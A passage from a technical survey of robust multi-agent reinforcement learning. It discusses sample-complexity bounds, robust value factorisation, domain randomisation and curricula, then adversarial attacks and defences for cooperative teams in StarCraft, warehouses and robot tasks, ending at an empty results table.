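| Shi and colleagues | Total variation, per joint action | Nash, correlated or coarse correlated | $SH^3D\prod_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
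| Jiao and Li | Contamination, per joint action | Coarse correlated | $SH^3D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^2$ | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| Shi, Gai and colleagues | Total variation around averaged dynamics | Coarse correlated, own definition | $SH^6D\sum_i A_i/\varepsilon^4$ | 2.5 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹² |
| Wang | Total variation, per joint action | Coarse correlated | $SA_*H^5D^4/\varepsilon^4$ | 6.25 × 10¹² | 6.25 × 10¹² |

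For contamination, $D$ is the smaller of $H$ and 1/θ, so the table uses θ = 0.2.

Wang's bound is smaller than DR-NVI's when

$$\frac{\prod_i A_i}{A_*} > \frac{H^2 D^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here the right-hand side is 100 × 125 / 0.01 = 1.25 million. For ten agents the left-hand side is 10⁹, and Wang's bound is 800 times smaller. For five agents the left-hand side is 10⁴, and Wang's bound is 125 times larger. Wang's bound becomes the smaller of the two at eight agents, or at ten if the required accuracy is 0.01.

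The constants are large, however. Wang's theorem gives the exact number of samples the algorithm draws, and with ten agents, 100 states and a 5% chance of failure, it is about 10¹⁷ per state, far more than anyone could simulate. The number of samples need not grow exponentially with the number of agents, but the algorithm isn't yet practical for a game of this size. Wang leaves open whether an algorithm could keep the dependence on $A_*$ with a sample count that grows only as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

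### Learning without a simulator

In online learning, agents have no simulator to query and learn only by playing episodes in the nominal environment. Farhat and colleagues measure the agents' progress by robust regret, which is the most any agent could have increased its worst-case return by deviating in each episode, summed over all episodes.

Their algorithm, MORNAVI, estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes and plans with robust backups, which are pessimistic about how the environment might change. It adds an optimistic bonus to the estimated value of joint actions that the agents have rarely tried, then plays an equilibrium of the resulting game.

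Total-variation sets can include transitions that never happen in the nominal environment. A robot that never tips over in training, for example, cannot learn what happens after a fall unless a simulator can start it on its side. Farhat and colleagues construct a game in which this missing data makes every algorithm's regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes, so the agents never learn a robust equilibrium.

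They avoid the problem by assuming that each agent has failure states, which give no reward and can never be left. The worst case then leads to a state whose value is known to be zero. Under this assumption, the sample bound has the same form as DR-NVI's, including the product of the action counts. The assumption fits a robot that breaks permanently when it falls, but not one that can get up in an unfamiliar position.

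Kullback-Leibler sets never include impossible transitions, so they need no such assumption. But their bound contains the factor $\exp(2H^2)$, which is about 7 × 10⁸⁶ for a horizon of $H = 10$. Farhat and colleagues say this factor can be replaced with one over the smallest positive transition probability, which is far smaller unless some transitions are extremely rare.

They also prove that some games force a regret of at least about $\sqrt{K \prod_i A_i}$ over $K$ episodes, even without impossible transitions. They argue that dependence on the product "may be inevitable", because agents must know the whole transition model to find its worst case. Wang, a co-author of that paper, later noted that the lower bound is for Nash equilibria, for which exponential growth is expected anyway. The batch algorithm finds a robust coarse correlated equilibrium without estimating the whole model, so the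 argument does not hold in general. It is not yet known whether agents can do this online, without a simulator.

An earlier online method, from Ma and colleagues' *Decentralized Robust V-Learning for Solving Markov Games with Model Uncertainty* (2023), avoids the product but assumes that the agents already have an accurate estimator of the robust backup. Farhat and colleagues consider obtaining that estimator the central difficulty. One version of the method also limits the size of the uncertainty sets to $p_{min}/H$, where $p_{min}$ is a lower bound on the probability of visiting a state and $H$ is the horizon. If $p_{min}$ is 0.01 and $H$ is 10, the limit is 0.001, so this version covers only very small changes in the environment.

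Offline learning uses only a fixed dataset. *Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting in two-player zero-sum games and adds a penalty to the value estimates to account for limited data. Its guarantee holds even if the data cover only part of the game. For more players, the bound on the data needed grows with the sum of the players' action counts, multiplied by a coefficient for how well the data cover what happens when one agent deviates from the equilibrium.

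Farhat and colleagues note that if the dataset contains all joint actions equally often, that coefficient itself contributes a factor of $\prod_i A_i$. With ten agents and ten actions each, any particular joint action makes up only one ten-billionth of such a dataset. Offline learning therefore needs few samples only if they were collected close to the equilibrium and to the deviations from it.

### Larger state spaces

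All the bounds in the table grow with the number of states, so they are useless for a robot with continuous position and speed. In *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, Gai and Shi (2026) instead use $d$ known numbers per agent, called features, to describe a state together with the agent's own action. The agent's expected rewards and nominal transition probabilities, averaged over its partners' actions, must be linear functions of these features for every policy the partners might use. Other environments in the uncertainty set need not be linear.

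The sets are again centred on dynamics averaged over the partners' policies. With a generative model, the algorithm samples a small, carefully chosen set of situations and generalises from them. It needs about $H^9 d^3/\varepsilon^4$ samples for a coarse correlated equilibrium, and this bound does not depend separately on the number of states or joint actions. It improves on the table-based method only when the number of features, $d$, is small. If each combination of state and the agent's own action has a separate feature, 100 states and ten actions give $d$ = 1,000 and $d^3$ = 10⁹, and the table-based method has the better bound.

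Gai and Shi also give an online version whose regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. Its agents gather data from environments inside the uncertainty set, including approximations of the worst one, whereas Farhat and colleagues' agents see only the nominal environment. Sampling from the uncertainty set avoids the problem of transitions that never occur in training, but someone must be able to alter the training environment deliberately, which is realistic on a test track but much less so on a public road.

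### What the bounds leave out

Every result here assumes that the agents see the full state. The robots at the door do not, and an agent that must remember its observations faces many more distinct situations. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4⁹, or about 262,000, possible histories after nine steps. The bounds also cover tables and linear functions of known features, but not deep networks, which have to learn their own features.

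All these algorithms take the radius as an input, and the sample bounds give no basis for choosing it. For total-variation sets, the bounds even fall as the radius grows, because each agent's values vary less across states. At a radius of 1, the worst case always leads to the worst next state, so the agents need no transition data.

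## Training cooperative teams for a changed environment

For teams that learn with deep networks and act on partial observations, most robust methods change either the values the networks learn to predict or the environments they train in.

### Nature as an extra player

An early deep method came from Zhang and colleagues in 2020. Their algorithm, R-MADDPG, extends MADDPG by training nature along with the agents. In each state, nature's policy against agent $i$, $\pi_{0,i}$, outputs that agent's reward for every joint action, within an uncertainty set. With the partners' policies held fixed, the agent and nature pull the same return in opposite directions:

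$$\max_{\pi_i} \min_{\pi_{0,i}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, \pi_{0,i}(s_t)[a_t]\Big]$$

Here $[a_t]$ selects the reward for the joint action the agents took. Each step brings three updates, where θ stands for the parameters of a policy and β for the step size:

1. The critic moves $Q_i(s,a)$ towards nature's reward plus the discounted value of the next state and joint action.
2. The agent makes its action more likely in proportion to the critic's estimate: $\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \beta \, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) \, Q_i(s,a)$.
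3. Nature lowers the reward for the joint action just taken: $\theta_{0,i} \leftarrow \theta_{0,i} - \beta \, \nabla \pi_{0,i}(s)[a]$.

Nature can also choose the dynamics, and Zhang and colleagues derive the gradient for that case, but their main experiments perturb only rewards. In one experiment, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. R-MADDPG and MADDPG did equally well with exact rewards, but R-MADDPG succeeded far more often when the rewards were very noisy. In a competitive game, an agent tried to occupy a target while a MADDPG adversary got in its way. The table gives the agent's average number of steps on the target.

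| Reward noise | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG agent | **16.76** | 6.23 | 3.75 | 1.37 |
| R-MADDPG agent | 5.05 | **10.15** | **7.21** | **5.35** |

When the rewards had no noise, the robust agent scored less than a third as much as the ordinary agent. The noise was random and centred on the true reward, so it did not change which policy was best. These experiments therefore show that agents can learn from unreliable feedback, but not that a trained team can cope with a changed environment, such as a slippery floor.

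### Why separate worst cases break a team

R-MADDPG gives each agent its own reward and its own nature player, whereas value factorisation has a single team reward. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues) shows that value factorisation can fail if each agent plans for its own worst case.

In the counterexample, two agents each choose action 1 or 2, and the environment is either $P_1$ or $P_2$. In both environments, the team's value is the sum of the two agents' values, as VDN requires.

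| Joint action | Value in $P_1$ | Value in $P_2$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | **0.7** |
| (1, 2) | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.4 |
| (2, 1) | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (2, 2) | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | **0.7** |

The first agent's own worst-case value is 0 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 2, so it picks action 2. The second agent's is 0.5 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2, so it picks action 1. The resulting joint action, (2, 1), guarantees 0.6, although two other joint actions guarantee 0.7. Each agent has compared one action's value in $P_1$ with the other action's value in $P_2$, and these two values never occur together in a single environment.

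Whether the agents choose optimally depends on an arbitrary constant. Adding 1 to the first agent's values in $P_2$ and subtracting 1 from the second agent's leaves the team's values unchanged, but both agents now pick action 2, which is optimal. Training does not control such constants, so the agents would choose optimally only by chance.

### One worst model for the whole team

Qu and colleagues replace the individual-global-max condition with a robust version, DrIGM. Let $Q_{tot}^{\mathcal{U}}(h,a)$ be the team's lowest value for joint action $a$ over the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, given the joint history $h$. The agents' separate choices must together maximise this worst-case value:

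$$\big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1^{rob}(h_1,a_1), \dots, \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n^{rob}(h_n,a_n)\big) \subseteq \arg\max_a Q_{tot}^{\mathcal{U}}(h,a)$$

To meet this condition, they find the joint action $\bar{a}$ with the best worst case and the model $P^{worst}$ in which $\bar{a}$ does worst. All agents then take their individual values from that one model:

$$Q_i^{rob}(h_i,a_i) = Q_i^{P^{worst}(h,\bar{a})}(h_i,a_i)$$

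Their first theorem states that these values satisfy DrIGM if every model in the set has individual values that satisfy the ordinary condition. A second theorem extends this to models that VDN, QMIX or QTRAN can factorise.

The definition alone is not enough, as the paper's counterexample shows. In it, $\bar{a}$ = (1, 1) is worth 0.7 in both environments, so either one counts as its worst model. The agents play (2, 1) with the values from $P_1$ and (1, 2) with those from $P_2$, and neither is robustly optimal. The paper reaches the right answer by taking one agent's values from $P_1$ and the other's from $P_2$, so the agents no longer share a model.

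The theorems assume a rectangular uncertainty set, but the set in the counterexample is not rectangular. Rectangularity repairs the argument because one model can then be the worst for every joint action at once, and all agents can use that model. If the example's set were made rectangular, this model would give the four joint actions the values 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The first agent should then match whatever the second does, which QTRAN can represent but VDN and QMIX cannot. Robust VDN and QMIX therefore have the guarantee only if the worst model suits their factorisation.

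Another assumption is that the agents' combined observations reveal the full state. This holds for the robots at the door if everything that matters is in an aisle one of them can see. It fails in StarCraft when an enemy is out of every agent's sight. The worst-case value then depends on the whole joint history, which makes it much harder to learn. Even when the assumption holds, each agent acts only on its own history. If one robot's best move depends on something only its partner sees, no individual value function for that robot can be right in every case.

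The third theorem covers deployment. If the test environment $P_{test}$ lies in the uncertainty set, then

$$Q_{tot}^{\mathcal{U}}(h,a) \le Q_{tot}^{P_{test}}(h,a)$$

The right-hand side is the value of continuing with the best policy for the test environment, which the team may not have learned. Exact robust planning gives the more useful guarantee that the robust policy itself earns at least its worst-case value in every environment in the set. Neither result is guaranteed when a network only approximates these values.

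### What changes in training

Ordinary value factorisation trains $Q_{tot}(h,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q_{tot}(h',\bar{a}')$, where $h'$ is the next joint history and $\bar{a}'$ collects each agent's own best action there. The robust versions change this target. With radius ρ, the two targets are

$$\text{Contamination:} \quad r + \gamma (1-\rho) \, Q_{tot}(h',\bar{a}')$$

$$\text{Total variation:} \quad r + \gamma \big[ (1-\rho)\,\eta - \max\{\eta - Q_{tot}(h',\bar{a}'),\, 0\} \big]$$

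The number η plays the same role as the cap on next-state values in DR-NVI. A separate network learns η for each state and joint action by maximising the average of the bracketed expression.

The rest of each algorithm stays almost the same. Robust VDN and QMIX combine the individual values as before. Robust QTRAN keeps its separate network for the joint value and its two extra losses. One loss trains the sum of individual values, plus a correction for the joint history, to match the joint value at the agents' chosen actions. The other penalises this corrected sum when it falls below the joint value for other actions.

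Contamination again acts like a smaller discount factor, which can greatly shorten the effective planning horizon. In the building task below, an episode has 288 steps and γ is about 0.997. A radius of 0.1 would cut the horizon from 288 steps (a day) to about ten (50 minutes).

Both targets also assume that the worst state is worth 0, but the building task has only negative rewards, so 0 is the best possible value there. If the next state is worth −100 and ρ is 0.1, the contamination target uses −90, which is optimistic. The derivation for total variation limits η to non-negative numbers, so with negative values the best choice is η = 0, which gives the ordinary target. Adding a constant to the training rewards could solve this, but Qu and colleagues describe such a shift only for the returns they report. Unless the training rewards were also shifted, any gains in this task cannot come from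 protection against the worst case.

### Heating buildings and StarCraft battles

The building task comes from SustainGym, a set of simulated energy problems. Each agent heats or cools one zone of a building, and the team loses reward for using energy and for missing the target temperatures. Each agent sees its own zone's temperature and shared readings such as the outdoor temperature, so together the agents observe the full state.

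Qu and colleagues trained teams on Tucson's weather and compared their methods with ordinary factorisation and with GroupDR. GroupDR comes from *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping* (Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, 2025) and trains for the worst case, meaning the lowest predicted reward among several known environments. Here it trained on five climates, including Tucson's. The scores below are averages over five runs, and the best possible score is 1.

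| Test | Method | Ordinary | GroupDR | Robust, total variation | Robust, contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson, other season | VDN | 0.877 | 0.624 | **0.898** | 0.869 |
| | QMIX | 0.895 | 0.499 | **0.916** | 0.911 |
| | QTRAN | 0.816 | 0.508 | **0.861** | 0.825 |
| New York, other season | VDN | 0.440 | 0.624 | **0.627** | 0.551 |
| | QMIX | 0.478 | 0.383 | **0.520** | 0.500 |
| | QTRAN | 0.654 | 0.520 | **0.733** | 0.682 |

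Total variation had the highest average in every row, but some margins are too small to mean much. In New York, robust VDN matched GroupDR, and the QMIX gain of 0.042 is smaller than the standard error of either score. Contamination made VDN slightly worse in the other Tucson season. Qu and colleagues report gains of 10–40% for the New York test, but the percentages depend on how they rescaled the returns. Before rescaling, robust VDN reduced the average daily penalty by a third, from 5,040 to 3,357.

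The robust methods also beat both baselines in a separate test that changed only the climate. Robust training sometimes helped even in Tucson, and Qu and colleagues suggest that it offsets errors from partial observation and separate decisions. For contamination, a shorter planning horizon would be a simpler explanation.

Qu and colleagues chose the radius by testing policies in Tampa and Honolulu, two of the five new climates in the climate test. They did not use New York to choose it, so the New York results are more convincing. Still, anyone who can test policies in several climates could also train in them. The experiment did not include an ordinary team trained on all five climates, so it cannot show whether robust targets work better than more varied training.

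In StarCraft, three units fought five, and the test added large random errors to the enemy positions the agents saw. Qu and colleagues report results only for contamination uncertainty sets, with VDN and QMIX. Sets with a small radius significantly raised the win rate, but those with a large radius lowered it. The theorem probably does not apply to this test, because errors in nearly every observation put the test environment far outside a small uncertainty set.

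### Averaging over many environments

Domain randomisation maximises expected return over many versions of a simulator. *Pessimism Principle Can Be Effective* (2025) says these versions are usually drawn from a uniform distribution. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of average to train teams whose dynamics, rewards and starting states change between episodes. It then tests the teams under conditions that may be new, where maximising the training average does not guarantee good performance.

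Small variations can be enough when the simulator is accurate. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the simulated drones' mass by up to 5% and their thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10%, and added delays of up to 40 milliseconds. The policies then flew real drones without further training, though the drones were rivals rather than teammates.

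Domain randomisation did much worse on a team of two wheeled robots in *IDEA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each method had ten runs per task on the real robots. The randomised policy succeeded in 30% of runs on open ground, 70% among obstacles, 40% at a narrow gate and none in a maze. IDEA succeeded in 100%, 90%, 90% and 80%.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that domain randomisation covers only the physical parameters in the simulator. In IDEA, the policy chooses simple moves and a feedback controller on each robot carries them out accurately. A forward move of 20 cm in simulation covered 19.4 cm on the real robots with IDEA and 13.4 cm with domain randomisation. The robots also exchange messages so that they start each move together, which slows them down. Because IDEA changes both control and timing, the comparison doesn't isolate the weakness of randomisation. IDEA itself also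 averages over many simulated layouts.

Liu, Iloglu and colleagues, who developed GroupDR, compared averaging with worst-case training more directly, using the same nine arrival patterns for both in a simulated Amazon warehouse. Each agent represents a package destination and requests chutes for it. Packages with no free chute have to go round again. With averaging, 2.16% of packages went round again, compared with 0.56% for worst-case training and 0.53% for policies trained separately for each pattern.

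These figures are averages over the nine patterns, so a policy that maximised the average reward should have done about as well as the robust one, apart from a small penalty for each chute. The ordinary policy's poor result suggests that it had not finished learning and that concentrating on the hardest pattern helped.

Training for the small warehouse took at least 2,900 seconds when the algorithm checked every pattern for the worst reward, but less than 300 when a network predicted the worst pattern. In a larger simulation with 120 destinations and 21 patterns, checking every pattern took about 924 hours. The robust policy there reduced the share of packages going round again by 80% compared with the ordinary policy, but the ordinary policy had trained on only one year's data, so some of that gain may come from more varied training.

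Maximizing average return is enough when one policy can do well in every environment that matters and training finds it. Suppose two robots can use a fast plan that earns 10 on a dry floor and 0 on a wet one, or a careful plan that earns 8 on either, and the floor is wet in 5% of episodes. If the robots can't detect water, the fast plan has the better average, 9.5, but fails completely on wet floors. If they can detect it, the policy with the best average uses the careful plan only when the floor is wet. This policy averages 9.9 and never earns less than 8, so a worst-case method could not guarantee more. Both robots must reach the same conclusion about the floor, though, because they may follow incompatible plans if only one notices the water.

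### Raising the noise in steps

A curriculum starts with an easy version of the task and makes it harder as the agents improve. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2023) adds a curriculum to R-MADDPG. The agents train at one noise level until they succeed, then skip any higher levels they can already handle. When there are two kinds of noise, the algorithm raises them in turn. The method requires a simulator with adjustable noise and a clear test of success.

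On the landmark task, the team could learn with reward noise of up to 47 when trained with the curriculum, compared with 9 without it. The curriculum also raised the limit for observation noise from 0.5 to 1.1 and for action noise from 2.0 to about 2.4.

A team trained on both action and observation noise succeeded in 96% of episodes with action noise of 3 alone and 93% with observation noise of 1 alone, but in only 26% with both at once. If the two kinds of noise caused failures independently, the success rate with both would have been about 89%. In two other games, training on two kinds of noise usually lowered the level of each that the agents could tolerate. Agrawal and colleagues show no results for three kinds at once, because the combination made learning difficult and reduced final robustness.

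Their baseline trained at one fixed noise level from the start. They did not test randomly drawn noise levels, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from raising the noise gradually and how much from training at several levels.

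## Training teams against faulty teammates and corrupted observations

Unlike most environment changes, which affect a whole team, a broken sensor or a hijacked robot affects one agent, and its teammates have to cope. In 2020, Lin and colleagues tested an ordinary team of five StarCraft units, trained with QMIX, that beat five identical enemies in 98.9% of battles. When they altered what one unit observed, the win rate fell to 0%.

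The attack first uses a learning algorithm to find which behaviour by that one unit would most reduce the team's reward, then changes the unit's observations to steer it into that behaviour. The unit typically walked away and hid until its team was almost defeated.

Simpler faults do nearly as much damage. When the same unit acted at random, the team won 3.4% of battles. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) disabled one randomly chosen unit on the same map, and a QMIX team never won. But four units can win that battle, since a team they had trained to expect breakdowns in coordination won 82% of battles with one unit disabled. Much of the QMIX team's losses therefore comes from what its four healthy units have learned, not from the missing firepower.

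### How little an attacker needs

*Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests QMIX and MAPPO in three ways. One test corrupted the agents' observations, another replaced one agent with a traitor trained to make the team lose, and the third reversed the sign of the largest 10% of rewards during training. The table gives win rates over 32 battles.

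| Test | QMIX, 5 against 5 | MAPPO, 5 against 5 | QMIX, 11 against 11 | MAPPO, 11 against 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted observations | 9.4% | 65.6% | 0% | 31.3% |
| One traitor | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Reversed rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With reversed rewards, the agents learned to run away because hurting an enemy brought a penalty. The paper's text states that both algorithms were below 15% with corrupted observations, but its results for MAPPO are 66% and 31%.

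Some of these attacks require access to the agents' networks. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) studies two kinds of attacker that know far less. The first can read and alter observations but never sees the agents' actions, rewards or networks. The second can alter observations without reading them. Both try to make the agents disagree about their situation, for instance so that each shoots at a different enemy.

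Across 22 tasks, the attacker that could read observations often did as much damage as one that had also recorded the agents' actions, and as few as 1,000 recorded steps could be enough. The blind attacker was effective in foraging and warehouse tasks but did barely more damage than random noise on three of six StarCraft maps. Andam and colleagues also point out that return can understate the harm. In one foraging task, the strongest perturbations made episodes nearly four times as long. Both attackers need a way to tamper with the sensors, which the study assumes they have.

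### Why false observations are harder in theory

An agent that faces uncertain dynamics still knows which state it is in, so it can prepare for the worst separately in each state. False observations take this away. Suppose a robot starts to the left or right of a door and earns 1 if it moves towards the door. An adversary can make its sensor report either side. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot moves right when the sensor reports "left", and $q$ the probability that it moves right when the sensor reports "right". Its worst-case values are

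$$V(\text{left}) = \min(p, q), \qquad V(\text{right}) = 1 - \max(p, q)$$

Always moving right guarantees 1 from the left side and 0 from the right, and always moving left does the reverse. A robust equilibrium, as defined for uncertain dynamics, requires that no agent can improve its worst case from any state. No policy is best from both sides, so this example has no robust equilibrium, even with a single agent.

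Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What Is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that the usual solution concepts can fail in this way for teams. They proposed maximising the worst-case value averaged over the starting states. If the robot starts on the left with probability 0.7, always moving right gets the best possible score on this objective, 0.7, but fails whenever the robot starts on the right. He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, kept the equilibrium concept and gave conditions under which a robust equilibrium exists.

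### Assuming the worst of every partner

M3DDPG, which Li, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2019, extends MADDPG. Agent $i$'s critic assumes that every partner will shift its next action slightly in the way that hurts agent $i$ most:

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \min_{\text{small } \epsilon} Q_i(s', a_i', a_{-i}' + \epsilon)$$

An exact search for the worst shift ε would be slow, so the algorithm approximates it with one gradient step for each partner $j$:

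$$\hat{a}_j = a_j - \alpha \nabla_{a_j} Q_i(s, a)$$

Simulating faults with a gradient step takes little compute, but it can miss harmful faults in a well-trained teammate. Such a teammate chooses the action with the highest shared value, and the gradient is usually zero at a maximum. Suppose the team's value is $10 - x^2$, where $x$ is the teammate's distance from its agreed position. At $x = 0$, a step proportional to the gradient leaves the teammate where it is, although a fault that moves it by 2 would lower the team's value by 4. This problem doesn't arise with opponents, because an opponent's best action is already the worst one for the agent.

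*Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested M3DDPG in StarCraft with a traitor on the team. In one battle, the traitor moved down the map and led two teammates after it, leaving the last teammate to face three enemies.

Agents that suspect every teammate can also become too cautious. Suppose two robots earn 10 by lifting a crate together and nothing if only one lifts, while the first robot can always earn 4 by moving a smaller load alone. The partner is faulty in one episode out of five, and it lifts three times in ten when faulty and nine times in ten otherwise. Relying on the partner earns 10 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 7.8 on average. A robot that expects the worst possible partner always works alone and earns 4. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information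 Regularization* that methods such as M3DDPG can lead agents to stop cooperating altogether.

### Penalising sudden changes in behaviour

ERNIE, by Bukharin and colleagues (2023), addresses small errors in what an agent sees. It adds a penalty to training that grows with how much an agent's policy can change when its observation $o$ changes slightly:

$$R(o) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} D\big(\pi(o+\delta), \pi(o)\big)$$

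Here $D$ measures the difference between two action distributions. Training approximates the worst δ by gradient ascent. In one version, the policy update also accounts for how the worst δ will change in response.

The penalty suits a robot that should not switch from "wait" to "go" because a sensor reading changed by a millimetre, but it is less suitable when a small change in input matters, such as a change in the one number that indicates whether a light is red or green.

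Lee, Kang and colleagues tested ERNIE on six StarCraft maps with small observation errors chosen to lower an agent's value estimate. Teams trained with ERNIE won 85% of games on average, compared with 74% for plain QMIX. A team trained directly on this kind of error won 97%, but ERNIE has the advantage that only the attack's maximum size has to be specified in advance.

### Working out which teammate is faulty

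Li, Guo and colleagues borrow the idea of a Byzantine failure from distributed computing, where a broken component may behave in any way and is not identified to the others. At the start of each episode, every agent receives a hidden type, θ, either sound or faulty. An adversary controls the faulty agents.

Earlier defences in effect maximise the worst-case value averaged over the prior probabilities of the types. Li, Guo and colleagues use each agent's current belief instead, given its history $H$ of observations and actions:

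$$\text{Prior only:} \quad \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)} \big[ \min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s) \big]$$

$$\text{With beliefs:} \quad \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid H)} \big[ \min_{\hat{\pi}} V_\theta(s) \big]$$

In the crate example, the robot begins with a belief of 0.2 that its partner is faulty. If the partner fails to lift, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.08), or about 0.64. Relying on the partner is still worth 5.2, so the robot tries again. A second failure raises the belief to 0.92 and lowers the value of relying on the partner to 3.5, so the robot switches to the smaller load. This approach keeps most of the benefit of cooperating with a sound partner and loses only two lifts if the partner is faulty.

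Li, Guo and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists for finite games of this kind. It may require agents to randomize their actions, whereas an ordinary cooperative team always has an optimal deterministic policy. They also prove that, as an episode grows longer, beliefs converge to the truth and the policy does at least as well as one that uses only the prior. This guarantee is limited because real episodes end, and a hijacked partner could lift reliably until a critical attempt.

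An agent would need its teammates' policies to compute exact beliefs about the types, and it doesn't have those policies after training. The algorithm therefore trains a network to predict the types from an agent's history, using the true types as labels. The adversary learns faster than the defenders, so the defenders always train against an attack close to the worst current one.

In the StarCraft test, four marines faced three, and one of the four could turn traitor. The team with the belief network did about as well as one that was told who the traitor was. Without the belief network, the same algorithm made mistakes. For example, when the traitor advanced, two wounded marines took it for help and retreated, leaving a badly wounded teammate exposed. Averaged over several kinds of attack, the full method earned about 25% more reward than the baselines in StarCraft and 6% more in a foraging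 task and a matrix game.

The StarCraft test is fairly easy, however, because the three loyal marines still match the enemy in number. Li, Guo and colleagues also allow only one faulty agent per episode, and its type can't change partway through, although a real motor can break at any time.

### Relying less on teammates

A team of $n$ agents has $2^n - 1$ possible fault patterns if any number of them can fail. That is 31 for five agents, 1,023 for ten and about 134 million for the 27 marines on one SMAC map. Methods that train on each pattern separately can't train enough on every one.

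Li, Xu and colleagues avoid the list altogether. Their method, MIR3, trains the team without any faults but subtracts a penalty from the reward at every step:

$$r_t - \lambda I(h_t; a_t), \qquad I(h;a) = \mathbb{E}_h \big[ D_{KL}\big(\pi(a \mid h) \,\|\, p(a)\big) \big]$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the team's actions depend on its histories. It compares the action probabilities after a particular history with the overall probabilities $p(a)$. Suppose a robot's partner goes half the time and waits otherwise. If the robot always copies its partner, the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. If it copies in 90% of cases and does the opposite in the rest, the mutual information is 0.37. If it ignores its partner, the mutual information is 0. The exact value is hard to compute for a neural network, so training uses an estimated upper bound.

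Li, Xu and colleagues reason that a faulty agent affects its teammates mainly through what they see, so its errors spread less if they react less to their histories. They contrast this approach with methods that reward agents for influencing one another, since closer coordination can make one agent's failure cause others to fail.

They also give a proof that the penalised return is a lower bound on an objective that combines normal performance with worst-case performance over fault patterns. The proof estimates what would happen under faults by reweighting fault-free play. In an earlier version, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), the weight at each step accounts for only the current action. An exact correction would multiply the weights of all the steps so far, because earlier faults change the states the team reaches. If a faulty agent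 always takes an action that its normal policy takes one time in ten, the correct weight is 10 after one step and 1,000 after three. The bound is therefore less convincing for faults that last a whole battle than for brief ones.

MIR3 was more robust than the baselines in StarCraft and two simulated robot swarms, where the researchers trained a new adversary against each finished policy. On real robots, its reward was 14.29% higher than the best baseline's. Li, Xu and colleagues report that a well-chosen penalty weight, λ, does not harm cooperation and sometimes improves it slightly. But the penalty applies to everything in an agent's history, including the positions of walls and enemies, so a large λ would also discourage useful reactions.

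### Attacks on coordination itself

Many adversaries used in training disturb one agent at a time, so its teammates learn to help it. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that exploits this by disrupting one agent for a single step, then disrupting the agents most likely to help it for the next three steps. The attack identifies them by estimating whose action values would change most after the initial disruption, and uses a learned model of the game to help choose a damaging moment.

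On the map with eight marines per side, the attack cut QMIX's win rate from 98% to 11% using only four steps of a battle. WALL, the matching defence, trains a team under this attack. The table gives average win rates over six maps.

| Training | No attack | Random actions | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no attack | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random actions | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
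| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | **99.4%** | **95.9%** | **93.6%** | **93.4%** |

ROMANCE trains against a varied population of evolved attackers, each of which targets single agents. WALL did better than ROMANCE even against attackers of that kind. In one recorded battle, WALL's healthy units moved in to protect the ones under attack.

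A year later, mostly the same researchers (Lee, Kang and colleagues) found an attack that WALL could not withstand. The attack randomly divides the team into two groups at the start of each episode. To cut the connection between them, it hides from each group the parts of its observations that depend most on the other group. With some probability, it also replaces the smaller group's actions with those least connected to what the other group is doing. In practice, this often makes units retreat.

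Their defence, interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL), trains the team under this attack. Whenever the team wins at least 80% of its battles, the upper limit on the probability of replaced actions rises by a tenth. These are the average win rates over the same six maps:

| Training | No attack | Wolfpack | Interaction-breaking | One unit disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
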